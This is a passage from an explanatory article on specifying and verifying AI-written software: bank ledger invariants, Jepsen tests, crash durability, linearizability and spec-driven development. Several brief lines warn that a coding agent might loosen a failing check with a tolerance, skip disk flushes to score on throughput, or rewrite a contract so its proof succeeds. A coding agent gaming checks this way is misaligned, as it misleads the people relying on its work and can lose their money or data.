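| A withdraws 20 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −170 | 0 |
| A pays B 30, with a fee of 1 | 49 | 80 | 40 | 1 | −170 | 0 |

The bank holds 170 in cash, of which it owes 169 to customers and has earned 1, so the minus sign on cash doesn't mean that the bank is in debt. Deposits, withdrawals and fees have all become transfers between accounts, and the balances always sum to zero. The lower bound now applies only to the customers' accounts.

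*On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (Ellerman, 2014) sets out the mathematics. A company begins with assets of 15,000, liabilities of 10,000 and equity of 5,000. The equation 15,000 = 10,000 + 5,000 can be rearranged as a set of entries that add up to zero. Using up 1,200 of stock credits assets and debits equity by 1,200, and these two entries also add up to zero. Adding them to the original set still gives zero, so the new equation, 13,800 = 10,000 + 3,800, must balance too. This is the induction step again, so a bank with millions of accounts needn't add them all up after each payment. It can check that the payment's entries sum to zero, and add up the whole ledger once a night.

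Ellerman also points out that the word "double" refers to the two sides of each account, both of which hold unsigned numbers. Textbooks often say that it refers to each transaction affecting at least two accounts, but that is true however the transaction is recorded. A program that stores one signed number per account, as in the table above, gets the same results as the two-sided method.

A zero sum doesn't show that the money went to the right place. The payments company Stripe addresses part of this problem by requiring more balances to be zero. In Stripe's *Ledger*, a charge first puts money into a clearing account, an intermediate account that should return to zero once the payment is complete. A second event then releases the money to the business. Suppose a charge of 30 belongs to business A but the release names business B. A's clearing account stays at 30 and B's goes to −30. The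 overall sum is still zero, but a simple search for nonzero clearing accounts finds both.

If both events had named B, the accounts would have cleared and the search would have found nothing. The search would also miss a payment that nobody recorded, so Stripe separately checks that every identifier in the source databases has a matching event in the ledger. A clearing account may properly hold money while a payment is under way, so its specification needs a deadline by which the account must be empty. Stripe reports that it ingests and verifies 99.99% of its dollar volume within four days.

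### A cent lost in rounding

A customer pays 100.00 and asks the bank to split it equally among three people. Each share is 33.333…, which the program rounds to 33.33, so the three shares total 99.99 and a cent is lost. Rounding can also create money. A third of 20.00 rounds to 6.67, and three such shares total 20.01.

Conservation exposes the error but does not determine who should get the odd cent. The specification must define that rule, for example by giving the first person 33.34 or by putting remainders into a separate rounding account belonging to the bank. It should also state amounts in whole cents so that the comparison is exact.

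If a check fails by one cent, a programmer may be tempted to allow a small tolerance, and a coding agent that can edit the check may do the same. A million payments that each lose a cent would then all pass, and 10,000.00 would be missing in total.

### The Jepsen bank test

Conservation is especially useful for testing databases that run many transactions at once, because the correct total doesn't depend on their order. Jepsen, a toolkit for testing databases spread over several machines, includes a workload called the bank test. It creates a set of accounts with a known total. Many clients then transfer random amounts between random pairs of accounts, while others repeatedly read all the balances. Often the test also kills machines, cuts network links or changes clocks. According to the documentation on cljdoc, each read must show non-negative balances that add up to the original total.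 The documentation also lists a generator that transfers money only between different accounts, which avoids the A-to-A problem.

The test found a serious fault in TiDB, a database whose makers promised snapshot isolation. Under that guarantee, each transaction sees the data as it stood at a single moment, so the total should never vary. But the total doubled in under thirty seconds on a cluster with no machines failing.

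Jepsen traced the fault to the way TiDB retried transactions that had conflicted with others. It repeated a transaction's writes without giving the client a chance to recompute them from fresh reads. With the three accounts from before, the fault works as follows:

1. One transaction reads 100 from A and 50 from B in order to move 30.
2. A second transaction moves 10 from A to C, so A holds 90 and C holds 10.
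3. The first transaction conflicts with the second, and the database retries it with the values worked out from the old reads, 70 for A and 80 for B.
4. The balances are 70, 80 and 10, and the total has risen to 160.

TiDB had a second retry mechanism that stayed on even when the documented setting for disabling retries was used. In one run, it raised the total from $100 to $136 shortly after a component crashed. Version 3.0.0-rc.2 turned both mechanisms off by default and passed.

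A wrong total can also help locate a fault. *Read skew leading to logical data corruption with tablet moves*, a bug report about the database Dgraph, includes a trace in which six balances add up to 100. In a later read, account 6 has dropped from 3 to 1 and the total is 98, with no obvious transfer to explain it. According to Yugabyte's *Jepsen testing*, the company runs the bank test on its own database, YugabyteDB, every day.

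The test has the same weaknesses as the invariant. A database that silently ignored every transfer would pass, because the total would stay the same and the lower bound would hold. So to test TigerBeetle, Kingsbury wrote a model of almost everything the database can do, in over 1,600 lines of code, and compared each reply with the model's, down to the error codes. The comparison found queries that left out some of their results, a fault that doesn't change any balance. TigerBeetle's makers paid for the tests and have since fixed the fault. A full model takes much more work than the few lines of a conservation check, but it finds most of the errors outside the one class that the check can find.

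### An online bank written from its specification

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) applies the idea to an AI-written program. Farchi, a researcher at IBM, wrote the specification in a mix of English and simple mathematics. ChatGPT wrote the code, which Farchi chose not to inspect line by line.

The specification described users and accounts, with each account belonging to exactly one user. Balances were whole numbers, zero or more. A transfer had a source user and account, a target user and account, and an amount. If the source account held enough, the amount moved; otherwise nothing happened. ChatGPT produced a 106-line simulation that made random transfers among three users and six accounts. It also proved that a transfer leaves the total unchanged, using the cancellation −m + m. The program checked that the total was the same before and after each transfer.

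The next version of the program added scheduled payments. It had a clock and a set of planned transfers, and at each tick it carried out those that were due. The program grew to 265 lines, but the invariant stayed the same, because scheduling a payment changes no balance and carrying one out is an ordinary transfer. Farchi then had ChatGPT prove by induction that the total stays constant under any sequence of four operations: a transfer, a refused transfer, scheduling a payment and carrying out the payments that are due. An advantage of conservation as a requirement is that a new feature needs a new proof step only if it changes balances in a new way.

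The proof of conservation missed some errors. In one experiment, Farchi deleted the check for sufficient funds from the specification and asked ChatGPT to prove that conservation was correct "or highlight why it is not". ChatGPT listed the missing rule among several ambiguities but still proved conservation, after changing the statement to allow negative balances. In another case, the contract it generated for transfers did not require the source account to belong to the source user, so a user could have spent somebody else's money. Farchi found this by reading the contract. The proof could not have revealed it, because spending from another user's account leaves the total unchanged.

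Three further problems got past the review. The specification lets the source and the target be the same account, which the proof does not cover. It also stores planned payments as a mathematical set, so two payments with the same accounts, amount and date would merge, and the payee would receive only one. Finally, Farchi credited ChatGPT with capturing the ownership rule in the contracts it proposed, but under its formula, two accounts with the same owner are the same account. That would limit each user to one account, while the specification gives each user two.

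Farchi was careful about a different weakness, which is that a check may never fail because it never ran in the situations that matter. ChatGPT proposed a list of situations to test: accepted and refused transfers of each type, different users and accounts, the whole life of a planned payment, and several transfers in one tick. Farchi judged that this covered every path that could break conservation, and code that ChatGPT also wrote reported 100% coverage. The list omits a transfer from an account to itself, the case most likely to break the total.

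The simulation's results are fairly good evidence that the program conserves money. The program recomputed the total before and after each transfer, and the total stayed the same on every checked step of every run. The runs may even have covered the case missing from the proof, a transfer from an account to itself. If the code drew accounts at random as the prompt asked, about one transfer in six was of this kind, and a program that mishandled these would soon have failed the check.

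The evidence for everything else is weak. Farchi calls the program correct on first generation because the log looked right to him, and he had also written the specification. He says that this is one case with no control condition, and that nothing establishes that the code follows the specification. A person skimming a log might well miss a merged payment. The simulation ran one transfer at a time, with no lost replies or crashes, so it couldn't show whether the program would handle them.

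### Finding the invariants

Conservation is the obvious rule for a bank, but the clauses that make it useful came from asking how a wrong program could still satisfy it. That works well once there is a first rule. To find one, Trail of Bits' *The call for invariant-driven development* recommends asking three questions before anyone writes code. The company reviews the security of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money.

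- What are the main invariants? The team should name the ten most important, and spend more time on the design if it cannot.
- How will the team check them? The answer affects the design. If somebody is to watch an invariant while the program is in use, the program has to report the relevant events.
- How will the team write them down and keep them in step with the code?

Trail of Bits distinguishes invariants of a single function from those of the whole system, and suggests recording each one in a table with the parts of the program involved and the method of checking. For complicated rules it recommends the order of a Hoare triple. Some entries for the bank might be:

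| ID | Invariant | Components | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | All accounts, including cash and fee income, sum to zero after every transaction | Every operation that changes a balance | Sum the entries of each transaction; sum the whole ledger nightly |
| M2 | If a payment has already succeeded (precondition) and the same request arrives again (command), no balance changes (postcondition) | `transfer`, store of identifiers | Send every test request twice |
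| M3 | The shares of a split payment add up to the amount paid | Payment splitting | Proof, or tests on amounts that don't divide evenly |
| M4 | Only the owner of an account can send money from it | `transfer`, login | Tests with the wrong user; human review |

Entries in such a table can be true but too weak. One of the company's examples is that no user's balance may exceed the total supply of a token. With a supply of 150, balances of 150, 150 and 0 obey this rule, although they total 300. A rule that the balances must add up to the supply would exclude them. The checks can also contain bugs. Trail of Bits found a faulty invariant check in the Uniswap V3 exchange that could have let an attacker empty any of its pools.

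Software can help with the other kind of search, for the stronger statement that makes an induction work. Researchers disagree about how much of this search is already automated. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) describes it as mostly automated for protocols that run across several machines. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it often takes experts weeks to months, and that asking a language model for a complete invariant is ineffective because one faulty clause invalidates all of it. Its system breaks the search into small tasks. In each, the model only has to find a clause that rules out particular bad states.

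These tools all start from a property that somebody has written down. Given "the balances add up to 150 when nothing is in transit", such a tool might well find the version that includes the money in transit, but it would not get from that property to the rule that a retried payment must happen only once.

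## Durable writes and correct behaviour under crashes and concurrency

If a power cut wipes out a payment that the bank has already confirmed, a check on the total won't reveal the loss. The balances go back from 70, 80 and 0 to 100, 50 and 0, which still add up to 150. The database that holds the accounts has to keep confirmed payments, and that needs its own requirement.

Liu and colleagues used the rule that `get(k)` returns the value of the last `put` to the key `k` for their key-value stores. This rule is enough while the machine keeps running and clients take turns. It doesn't cover a machine that stops halfway through a `put`, and it doesn't determine which `put` was last if two clients call it at the same moment.

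### What may come back after a crash

A store that keeps all its data in memory obeys the rule until a power failure erases the data. A strict reading of the rule forbids this loss, but it also forbids losing a `put` that was still in progress when the power failed, and no store can finish a request it has only half received. The requirement therefore has to specify which writes clients may rely on.

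The usual dividing line is the reply. A write is committed once the store has acknowledged it, meaning that it has reported success to the caller. Durability is the guarantee that a committed write survives later crashes. It is a rule about histories, which are whole sequences of requests, replies and crashes:

*After any crash and recovery, `get(k)` returns the value of the last acknowledged write to k, or of a later write to k.*

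Suppose k starts at 0. A client calls `put(k, 1)` and the store acknowledges it. The client then calls `put(k, 2)`, and the power fails before any reply arrives. After the restart, the client calls `get(k)`.

| Result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | This is the last acknowledged write |
| 2 | allowed | The write reached the disk, but the reply never got out |
| 0 | forbidden | The store has lost an acknowledged write |
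| "not found" | forbidden | The store has lost an acknowledged write |
| Some bytes of 1 and some of 2 | forbidden | No client wrote this value |

The client is in the same position as the phone that got no reply from the bank. A test that accepts only 1, or only 2, would reject correct stores.

As with other prohibitions, a useless store can obey this rule, either by never acknowledging anything or by never finishing its recovery. The specification therefore also needs separate deadlines for replies and for recovery.

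Some applications need less than this. For crashes, the requirement card in Liu and colleagues' experiments specified only monotonicity, meaning that a thread's second request never survives without its first. A store can therefore lose its most recent acknowledged writes, and the rule, read literally, even permits a store that comes back empty. The team configured the established databases with similarly weak guarantees, for example by switching off RocksDB's log, so the speed comparison was fair in this respect. But a bank that copied the card could end up with a database that loses confirmed payments.

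### When requests overlap

The standard correctness condition for simultaneous requests is linearizability, which Herlihy and Wing defined in 1990. Operations are linearizable if each one behaves as if it took effect at a single instant between its start and its end. Checking a history means looking for an order in which the operations, run one at a time, would have given the same replies. Overlapping operations can go in either order, but an operation that ended before another began must come first.

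Suppose k holds 100 and two clients call `add(k, 10)` at the same time. Whichever call takes effect first, k should end at 120. A faulty store allows a lost update, in which both threads read 100, calculate 110 and write 110. Both clients receive a success message, but k holds 110, which neither order of the calls could produce.

Whether linearizability prevents lost additions depends on what counts as one operation. If the store offers only `get` and `put`, each client must do the addition itself. Suppose two clients each want to add 10. Both call `get` and receive 100, then both call `put(k, 110)`. Every reply is consistent with the order get, get, put, put, so the store is linearizable, but one addition is lost. To prevent this, the specification must provide `add` as a single operation or let clients group a read and a write into a transaction.

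The same definition covers crashes. There must be one order that includes every acknowledged operation, includes each interrupted operation either completely or not at all, and is consistent with every reply from before and after the crash. This is slightly stronger than the durability rule for a single key. Suppose another client had read the value 2 just before the power failed. The single-key rule would still let the store come back with 1, although somebody may already have acted on the 2. The combined rule forbids this, because the client could not have read 2 in any order that leaves out `put(k, 2)`. Some file systems let a program read data that a crash then removes, so the specification should state whether this is acceptable.

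### The log, the flush and the reply

The transfer of 30 from A to B changes two places on the disk, and a crash can come between them. The usual protection is a write-ahead log. Chen, Ziegler and colleagues (2015), in *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, describe one in FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. In a database, the steps would be:

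1. Write the new values, A = 70 and B = 80, to a separate area of the disk, the log.
2. Flush the log, which means waiting until the disk has really stored it.
3. Write a commit record, which marks the log entry as complete, and flush again.
4. Acknowledge the transfer.
5. Copy the values to their usual places, flush them and clear the log.

After a crash, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it replays the log by copying the values into place. Otherwise it clears the log, and the old balances remain. If the machine crashes again during recovery, the procedure starts over. This is harmless because the log contains final values. Setting A to 70 twice leaves 70, whereas subtracting 30 twice from the original 100 would leave 40.

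The flushes are necessary because an operating system may confirm a write before the data reaches the disk. As Redpanda's *Why `fsync()`* explains, the system first copies the data into its own memory. The copy survives if the application crashes, but not if the machine loses power. A program that needs to be sure the data is on disk must call `fsync`, which waits for the disk to finish the write.

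Chen and colleagues model each disk block as a pair ⟨v, S⟩, where v is the latest value and S is the set of older values that the block could hold after a crash.

| Step | Block | Possible values after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ⟨0, {}⟩ | 0 |
| Write 1 | ⟨1, {0}⟩ | 0 or 1 |
| Write 2 | ⟨2, {0, 1}⟩ | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Flush | ⟨2, {}⟩ | 2 |

The durability rule requires the store to flush after writing 1 and before acknowledging `put(k, 1)`, because a crash before the flush could bring back 0. Without a crash, every read returns the latest value whether or not the store has flushed, so ordinary tests can't detect a missing flush.

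Flushing every write to disk is slow, so it is tempting to acknowledge writes while they are still only in memory. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) tested JetStream, the part of the NATS messaging system that is supposed to keep every acknowledged message. Its documentation described an acknowledged message as "successfully persisted", but by default JetStream acknowledged messages immediately and flushed them to disk only every two minutes. In one test with simulated power failures, it lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages, about thirty seconds' worth. According to the NATS documentation, flushing after every message reduces throughput to a few hundred messages a second. A coding agent scored on throughput would gain a lot from the same shortcut.

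NATS relies on keeping copies on several machines, which are unlikely to fail together. Kingsbury objects that floods, fires and grid failures can hit several sites at once, and also shows that a single power failure can be enough. Take a cluster of three machines, X, Y and Z, in which two form a majority:

1. X and Y hold a message in memory, and the cluster acknowledges it. Z hasn't received it yet.
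2. Y loses power and restarts without the message.
3. X stops responding for a while. Y and Z now form a majority and carry on as if the message had never existed.

JetStream lost acknowledged messages in a test that combined one simulated power failure with paused processes. Different machines kept returning different sets of messages after the faults ended.

Acknowledging a write before flushing it to disk can be a reasonable choice if users know about it. YugabyteDB and Kafka do so by default, while etcd, MongoDB and ZooKeeper flush first. NATS has since documented the risk. A specification that says only "writes are durable" is therefore too vague. It should state which failures an acknowledged write survives: a crash of the program, a power failure on one machine, or a power failure on all machines at once.

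### What the disk has to do

Flushing before the reply works only if the disk behaves as the designer assumed. The disk must store data when told to, and it must write pieces of a certain size completely or not at all. *PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues) gives this size as 512 or 4,096 bytes for hard drives and only 8 bytes for persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power. A value of 100 bytes takes up at least 13 pieces of 8 bytes. If the power fails while a program is overwriting the value in place, any subset of the 13 pieces may have changed, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible results, and all but two are mixtures of the old and new values.

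A store can avoid the problem by writing the new value to unused space, flushing it, and then switching an 8-byte pointer from the old value to the new one. The pointer then leads to a complete value no matter when a crash happens.

The disk must also keep stored data unchanged, or at least let the program detect a change. LeBlanc and colleagues assume a limit on the number of damaged bits, low enough for a checksum to catch every error. Kingsbury found that after single-bit errors in files on two of five machines running NATS, three machines lost up to 78% of the acknowledged messages. One of those three had no damaged files. Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that it was still working on how NATS handles damaged files.

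A proof about crashes has to include these assumptions. It must also cover the states a program passes through while running, because a crash can expose them and a Hoare triple describes only the states before and after. Chen and colleagues add a crash condition to the triple, which must hold at every point where the machine could stop. For the transfer, the crash condition is that recovery would produce either both old balances or both new ones. The same condition must hold throughout recovery, so that recovery can safely start again.

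LeBlanc and colleagues get a similar guarantee from ordinary preconditions. Before each write to the disk, the programmer must prove that the system can properly recover from every state a crash could leave behind. Common verification tools support this approach, and the team used it to build CapybaraKV, a key-value store about as fast as similar stores without proofs.

Suppose such a store runs on a disk that confirms a flush before storing the data, one of the model gaps that Krentsel and colleagues describe. The block that should be ⟨2, {}⟩ is still ⟨2, {0, 1}⟩, so an acknowledged write can disappear, and the proof does not limit how much data this disk could lose. The proof still rules out mistakes in the store's own logic, and it provides a written list of assumptions to check against the hardware.

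### Bugs in systems that had proofs

To find out how often such assumptions fail, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data on several machines. They found 16 bugs, which they report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

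| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server deletes its old data before the new data is safe |
| Specification | 2 | A rule against carrying out a request twice is missing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| The protocols by which the machines agree | 0 | |

Verdi was the only one of the three that stored data durably, and three of its bugs were in the unproved code that did this. The server saved a snapshot of its whole state every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between these steps lost the data. In another bug, the server treated any failure to open the snapshot file as a missing snapshot. A temporary error, such as too many open files, made it answer as though none of the earlier operations had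 happened.

The third bug came from assuming that every log entry was complete. If a crash cut off the last entry, the server crashed again each time it tried to recover. It lost no acknowledged data, so it still met the durability rule, but it was unusable until an administrator removed the broken entry by hand. This would have violated a rule that set a deadline for recovery.

IronFleet's specification lacked the once-only rule from the bank example. IronFleet did recognise repeated requests, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that linearizability, as they understood it, doesn't include carrying out each request only once, and they added a comment to the code to say so. A user who assumed it did could have lost money even though the system's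 proof was valid.

*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes the 16 as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues counted only two in specifications, and most were in code that no proof covered. None was a protocol bug, which is good evidence for verification. The team found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, at least one in each system. The comparison is rough because those systems were much larger and had many more users to report problems, and because three research prototypes are a small sample.

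### Two fast databases with concurrency faults

Fast databases generally run several threads on shared memory, but none of the three verified systems did. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of using Jitskit, the system from Liu and colleagues' experiments, to build databases of this kind.

In one experiment, Jitskit had a budget of 50 dollars to write a fast key-value store for a cluster whose machines can read each other's memory directly over the network. It produced a B+ tree, an index that keeps its keys in sorted blocks. The tree was fast but lost updates. The researchers had wanted strong consistency, and they attribute the failure to gaps in the plain-language description of how several operations should behave together.

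Concurrent writes can make a B+ tree lose even a simple `put`. If two clients insert the keys 5 and 6 into the same block, each client's thread may copy the block before the other has written its change back. Each thread then adds its own key and writes back its copy. The later write replaces the earlier one, so one key disappears although the store has acknowledged both. Zheng and colleagues don't describe the fault in their tree in this detail, so that fault may have worked differently.

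In a separate experiment, Jitskit wrote a database for machines that share memory through a hardware link called CXL. It was fast and performed well as the load grew, but it was not linearizable because it contained a data race, in which threads used the same memory at the same time without proper coordination. The automatic checks missed the race, which a person found by reading the code. The two cases show that such faults get through, but the team describes each experiment in only a few sentences and gives no failure rates, so the frequency is unclear.

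The rest of the paper is mostly a plan. Zheng and colleagues propose SpecLib, a library of reusable formal specifications for databases, which they have not yet built. It would have three parts:

- Shared mathematical models, such as a map from keys to values and a history of calls and replies.
- Specifications of individual operations, such as reads, writes, range scans and the steps of a transaction.
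- Specifications of consistency, such as linearizability.

A designer would choose, for example, `get`, `put` and `delete` with linearizability, and an AI agent would combine the matching parts into one contract. A tool would first search each fast candidate for an execution that breaks the contract. If it found none, agents would write a proof for Verus to check. In the team's early trials, writing proofs used substantially more tokens than writing the code.

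The idea is attractive because experts would review each part once and many projects could use it. If somebody found a gap, they could repair that part without letting an agent rewrite the whole contract to make its proof succeed. But the designer would still have to choose the right parts. A store with linearizable `get`, `put` and `delete` can lose an addition that a client makes with a `get` followed by a `put`, as in the earlier example. If the team intended its guarantee to cover such combinations, its sample contract would not have been enough, and the designer would have to add transactions.

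The plan also leaves out crashes. A history containing only calls and replies can't represent a power failure, so the library would need crash events and a model of the disk like the one LeBlanc and colleagues wrote.

Parts of a specification that make sense separately may be impossible to combine, which Zheng and colleagues list as an open problem. For example, the NATS documentation describes JetStream as linearizable and also sets the goal that it must "always be available". Kingsbury points out that no system can do both when the network may fail, because a machine cut off from the others must either refuse requests or risk giving outdated answers.

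### Crash and fault-injection tests

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose during a test. To look for lost messages, Kingsbury had several clients send numbered messages to JetStream and recorded which ones it acknowledged. Meanwhile, the test stopped processes, cut network links or damaged files. At the end, it repaired everything, read the messages back and counted as lost any acknowledged message that nobody could read. Testers can run this check without knowing how the database works, so it suits a program that an agent has just written.

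The result of a crash test depends on the kind of crash and when it happens. Killing the database process leaves the operating system's copy of the data intact, so a store that acknowledges writes before flushing them to disk may pass. JetStream 2.12.1 lost nothing in the tests with simple process crashes. Kingsbury found the missing flushes with LazyFS, a file system that can discard everything the program hasn't flushed. In the run that lost 131,418 messages, everything from the first 125 seconds survived, probably because of the two-minute flush. A power failure just after a flush would have erased very few messages.

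Testers of file systems have tried to cover possible crashes systematically. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) examined 26 crash bugs reported in Linux file systems over five years. Most needed only a short sequence of operations to trigger them, so the team built two tools, CrashMonkey and ACE, to generate such sequences and test them with simulated crashes. In two days on 65 machines, the tools reproduced 24 of the 26 bugs and found 10 new ones. According to *Crashmonkey and ACE*, a fuller account of the same work, seven of the new bugs had been in Linux since 2014.

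The tools also found a crash bug in FSCQ. FSCQ's proof covers any sequence of crashes, but the running file system also depends on a driver and libraries outside the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test this kind of boundary between verified and unverified code. It delivers network packets twice or in the wrong order, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so the figure may overstate how well it would do on a new system.

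Each of these methods can miss faults outside its assumptions. CrashMonkey and ACE test only short sequences and missed two of the known bugs. LazyFS keeps everything the program has flushed, so it can't expose a real disk that confirms a flush too early. Kingsbury's test looked for missing messages but didn't check their order or whether JetStream was linearizable.

Concurrency faults are even harder to find by testing, because they may depend on two threads reaching the same place within a tiny fraction of a second. The half-overwritten value in Liu and colleagues' experiments appeared in 3 of 675 million reads. At that rate, a test with a million reads would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of revealing it.

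## Writing the requirements in structured prose

Most people who write requirements for coding agents write them in prose, as in "an acknowledged write must survive a power failure". Since 2025, a growing number have followed a practice called spec-driven development. The agent usually drafts the requirements, a design and a task list from a short request, and it writes the code only after a person has corrected and approved them. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person types a request into a chat, tries the result and asks for changes, and the requirements are lost when the chat ends.

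Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, and 92% of the files dated from 2026. One app generator created 13,749 of the projects. The term "spec-driven development" covers several practices, and Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, called its definition "still in flux". Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, sorts the practices by what happens to the specification once the code exists. Some teams stop maintaining it, and others update it whenever the code changes. A few edit only the specification and have a tool regenerate the code from it.

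### From a request to a task list

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, follows the usual order of work. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user describes a feature in a few sentences, and Kiro generates three files, one after another.

| File | What Kiro writes | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| `requirements.md` | User stories, required behaviour, edge cases and errors | Adds missing cases and confirms that the requirements are right |
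| `design.md` | Components, data models, error handling and a testing strategy | Checks that the design is feasible and meets the requirements |
| `tasks.md` | Separate pieces of work, with their expected results and dependencies | Reviews the breakdown, sets priorities and starts the work |

The agent then carries out the tasks one at a time or all together. If the user changes the requirements, Kiro can update the design and the tasks to match. Users can also begin with the design, or ask Kiro to search the requirements for conflicts and gaps. Kiro's *Feature Specs* describes a faster mode, Quick Spec, in which Kiro asks questions at the start and then produces all three files without stopping for approval.

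Spec Kit, GitHub's equivalent toolkit, has similar steps. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists seven, including one for writing a "constitution" of principles for the whole project and another for resolving ambiguities. A bank could put "all accounts sum to zero after every transaction" in its constitution, so nobody has to repeat it for each new feature.

The method depends on somebody reading the files. Otherwise, the agent is still guessing what the user wants, but in a requirements file instead of in the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* tells users to look for omissions and edge cases at every step. But Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most of those who used the tools, rather than built them, read specifications only partly or had another agent review them. In the 266 established projects that the team examined closely, 98.3%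 of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots had written 68.5% of the line-by-line comments, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere. Reading the files properly also takes skill. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), an account of a university course, warns that the method demands more expertise than vibe coding because developers must understand and verify what the agent has written.

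### The EARS sentence patterns

Kiro writes its requirements in a form of EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, introduced it in 2009 at the engine maker Rolls-Royce. It has five basic patterns, shown here with examples for a bank:

| Use | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | The system shall … | The bank shall record every transaction in the ledger. |
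| Response to an event | When …, the system shall … | When a customer requests a valid transfer, the bank shall move the amount. |
| Unwanted situation | If …, then the system shall … | If the payer's balance is too low, then the bank shall refuse the transfer and change no balance. |
| Applies during a state | While …, the system shall … | While an account is frozen, the bank shall refuse withdrawals from it. |
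| Optional feature | Where …, the system shall … | Where an account has an overdraft, the bank shall print its limit on each statement. |

The patterns can be combined. For example, reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but could be catastrophic in the air. One requirement therefore begins "While the aircraft is on-ground, when reverse thrust is commanded" and specifies that the reverser be enabled. Another begins "While the aircraft is in-flight, if reverse thrust is commanded" and specifies that it be blocked.

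Mavin and colleagues tried the patterns on part of an airworthiness regulation for aircraft engines. They rewrote 36 requirements as 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. Ambiguity and vagueness decreased but did not disappear. They counted no remaining omissions, but caution that they have no evidence that they caught every missing requirement. The sample was small, and the people who judged the results had also designed the patterns.

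Unwanted situations have their own keyword, "If", because in the team's experience early requirements often omit them. A reviewer can search for "If" to see which failures the document covers. Kiro's documentation gives only the "When" pattern and uses it for errors too, so reviewers can't find them this way. A requirement can also follow the pattern and still leave the main decision to the agent. One of the documentation's examples begins "WHEN a user submits valid registration data" but doesn't define "valid", although the documentation calls requirements in this form unambiguous.

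### Rewriting a request for photo sharing

GitHub and Piskala both use "add photo sharing to my app" as an example of a vague request. In Piskala's improved version, users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB. The app stores them in S3, Amazon's storage service, under names that begin with the user's ID, and shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels. Only the uploader can delete a photo.

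Piskala considers this enough for an agent to write code that matches the intent. However, the rules don't cover who may see the photos, which is the main question about a sharing feature. An agent could make every photo public without breaking any of them. A fuller version might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | When a signed-in user uploads a photo, the app shall store it and show it in that user's album. |
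| Behaviour | When the owner shares a photo with another user, the app shall let that user see it. |
| Behaviour | When the owner deletes a photo, the app shall hide it from other users at once and erase every copy within 30 days. |
| Behaviour | When a user reports a photo, the app shall keep a copy for the moderators for 90 days. |
| Limits | The app shall accept JPEG and PNG files of at most 10,000,000 bytes, measured before any shrinking. |
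| Limits | When a photo's longer side exceeds 1,024 pixels, the app shall shrink it to 1,024 and keep the proportions. |
| Prohibition | The app shall show a photo only to its owner, to users the owner has chosen and, after a report, to moderators. |
| Prohibition | The app shall not reveal the location recorded in a photo file to other users. |
| Failure | If a file is too large or has the wrong format, then the app shall store nothing and tell the user why. |
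| Failure | If an upload breaks off, then the app shall store nothing. |
| Failure | If a completed upload arrives again with the same identifier, then the app shall keep only one copy. |
| Left open | The agent may choose the storage service, the album's layout and the image-processing library. |
| Priority | The duty to keep a photo after a report overrides the duty to erase it. Once the 90 days end, the app shall erase it. |

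Piskala's version doesn't specify whether the size limit applies before or after shrinking. Shrinking a photo from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 768 makes its file much smaller, so an agent that measured the file afterwards might accept uploads of 30 MB.

The rule about location is easy to forget because sharing works just as well without it. Phones can record where a photo was taken, so somebody who shares a picture of a new sofa may also share their home address. A tester who only looks at the picture would not notice the location.

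The priority rule settles a conflict between deletion and reporting. Suppose one user reports an abusive photo on 1 March and its owner deletes it the same day. The app must erase every copy by 31 March, but it must also keep a copy for the moderators until 30 May. Between those dates, no program can obey both rules. Separate tests of deletion and reporting would both pass without the priority rule, and the agent would decide which requirement to break. The company should make this decision, probably with a lawyer.

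The "left open" row lists points the agent can decide freely, and it shows a reviewer that nobody forgot them. Piskala's version requires S3. If the company already keeps its data there, the design document is a good place for that requirement; otherwise there may be no reason to have it. Even the longer version has gaps, such as whether an owner can stop sharing a photo.

### How much to write

A short specification can be enough for a complete program. In March 2026, Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. It covered the agent's command-line options, its handling of conversations and errors, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads their results. The experiment then had two steps:

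1. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the specification and the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". It produced a working agent without any manual edits.
2. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction, and built another working agent.

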